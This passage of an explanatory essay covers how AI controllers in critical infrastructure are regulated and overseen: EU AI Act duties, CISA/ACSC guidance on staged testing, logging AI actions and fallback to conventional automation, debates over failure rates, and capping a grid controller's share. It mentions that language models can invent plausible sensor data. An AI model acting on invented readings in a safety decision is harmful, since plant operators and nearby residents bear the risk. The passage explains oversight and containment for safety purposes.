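The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for such systems include risk management, good training data, logging, human oversight, and appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and security. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Because the category covers safety components, it may be unclear whether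 it includes a controller that only saves energy.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC addresses industrial AI most directly, though it is not legally binding. The agencies say that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. They want owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. If owners do choose AI, the agencies want them to test it on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then on the working process.

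Once the AI is running, the agencies want owners to keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. Safety procedures should cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass it. Owners should return to conventional automation if, for example, the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. The agencies also advise limiting active control without a person in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for some processes.

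The agencies warn against using language models for safety decisions because these models can invent plausible data. Acting on an invented pressure reading is no safer than acting on a forged one. The agencies are cautious about other kinds of learned controller but do not rule them out.

The guidance does not specify the thresholds. Its worked example is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets such as 25% less downtime. Those numbers suit an advisory system, where a mistake means replacing a part too early. The tank's owner would have to work out equivalent numbers for active control, such as the limit of one valve activation a year.

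### Failure rates or limited consequences

Engineers disagree about whether owners should have to show a software failure rate before deployment. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives a practical reason to measure it. British safety law commonly requires owners to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and an owner who doesn't know how often the software fails cannot tell whether a second shut-off valve would be worth its price. Ashmore accepts that measuring the rate is not always practical. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and owners who only follow the standard may miss worthwhile improvements.

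The best argument for requiring numerical safety claims is that people bear the risk if a particular system turns out to be unsafe. Strigini points out that most large airliner types have had low accident rates, but the regulator has to decide whether a particular new type will be one of the rare exceptions that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. Asking for a number shows how weak the evidence is, because even under ideal assumptions, many claims of great safety would take far more operating experience to support than anyone has recorded.

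But a demand that nobody can meet may only encourage people to invent numbers. Some specialists in the statistics agree. Ladkin (2005) wrote of claims to extremely low failure rates that cannot be demonstrated: "Best simply to give them up." Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* advises designing a system so that only a few parts, which interact in simple ways, enter the reliability calculation. The float switch is one such part. Its failure rate can be measured, so the owner doesn't need a failure rate for the network.

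Where no float switch is available, developers usually deploy a few units first and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable, because even a well-supported claim of very high reliability could be wrong. They offer a method for limiting the risk at each step.

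After 10,000 hours without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 hours under the 3/n rule, so the next 10,000 hours could bring three failures. Gradual deployment is therefore acceptable only if people can survive the first failure and the developers learn of it quickly. For cars, the second condition is in doubt. IIHS warns that the US crash-data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so a rising number of crashes could mean worse software or more driving.

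Delay has drawbacks too. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Strigini notes that this raises an ethical question about transferring risk between future and current users. The argument for early release is fairly strong for cars that already seem to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. It is much weaker for a chemical plant, where waiting another year wastes steam and the people living nearby would bear the risk of going ahead.

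A power grid can't be safely switched off, and there is no fleet of identical grids to test. But its operator can limit the damage a learned controller could do by limiting how much of the grid it controls. The small gas and hydro grid that Phillips and colleagues analysed could survive a sudden loss of 2.19 MW of generation. If a learned controller ran no more than 2 MW, even its worst command, switching everything off at once, would not push the frequency low enough to disconnect customers, as long as nothing else failed in the same few seconds.
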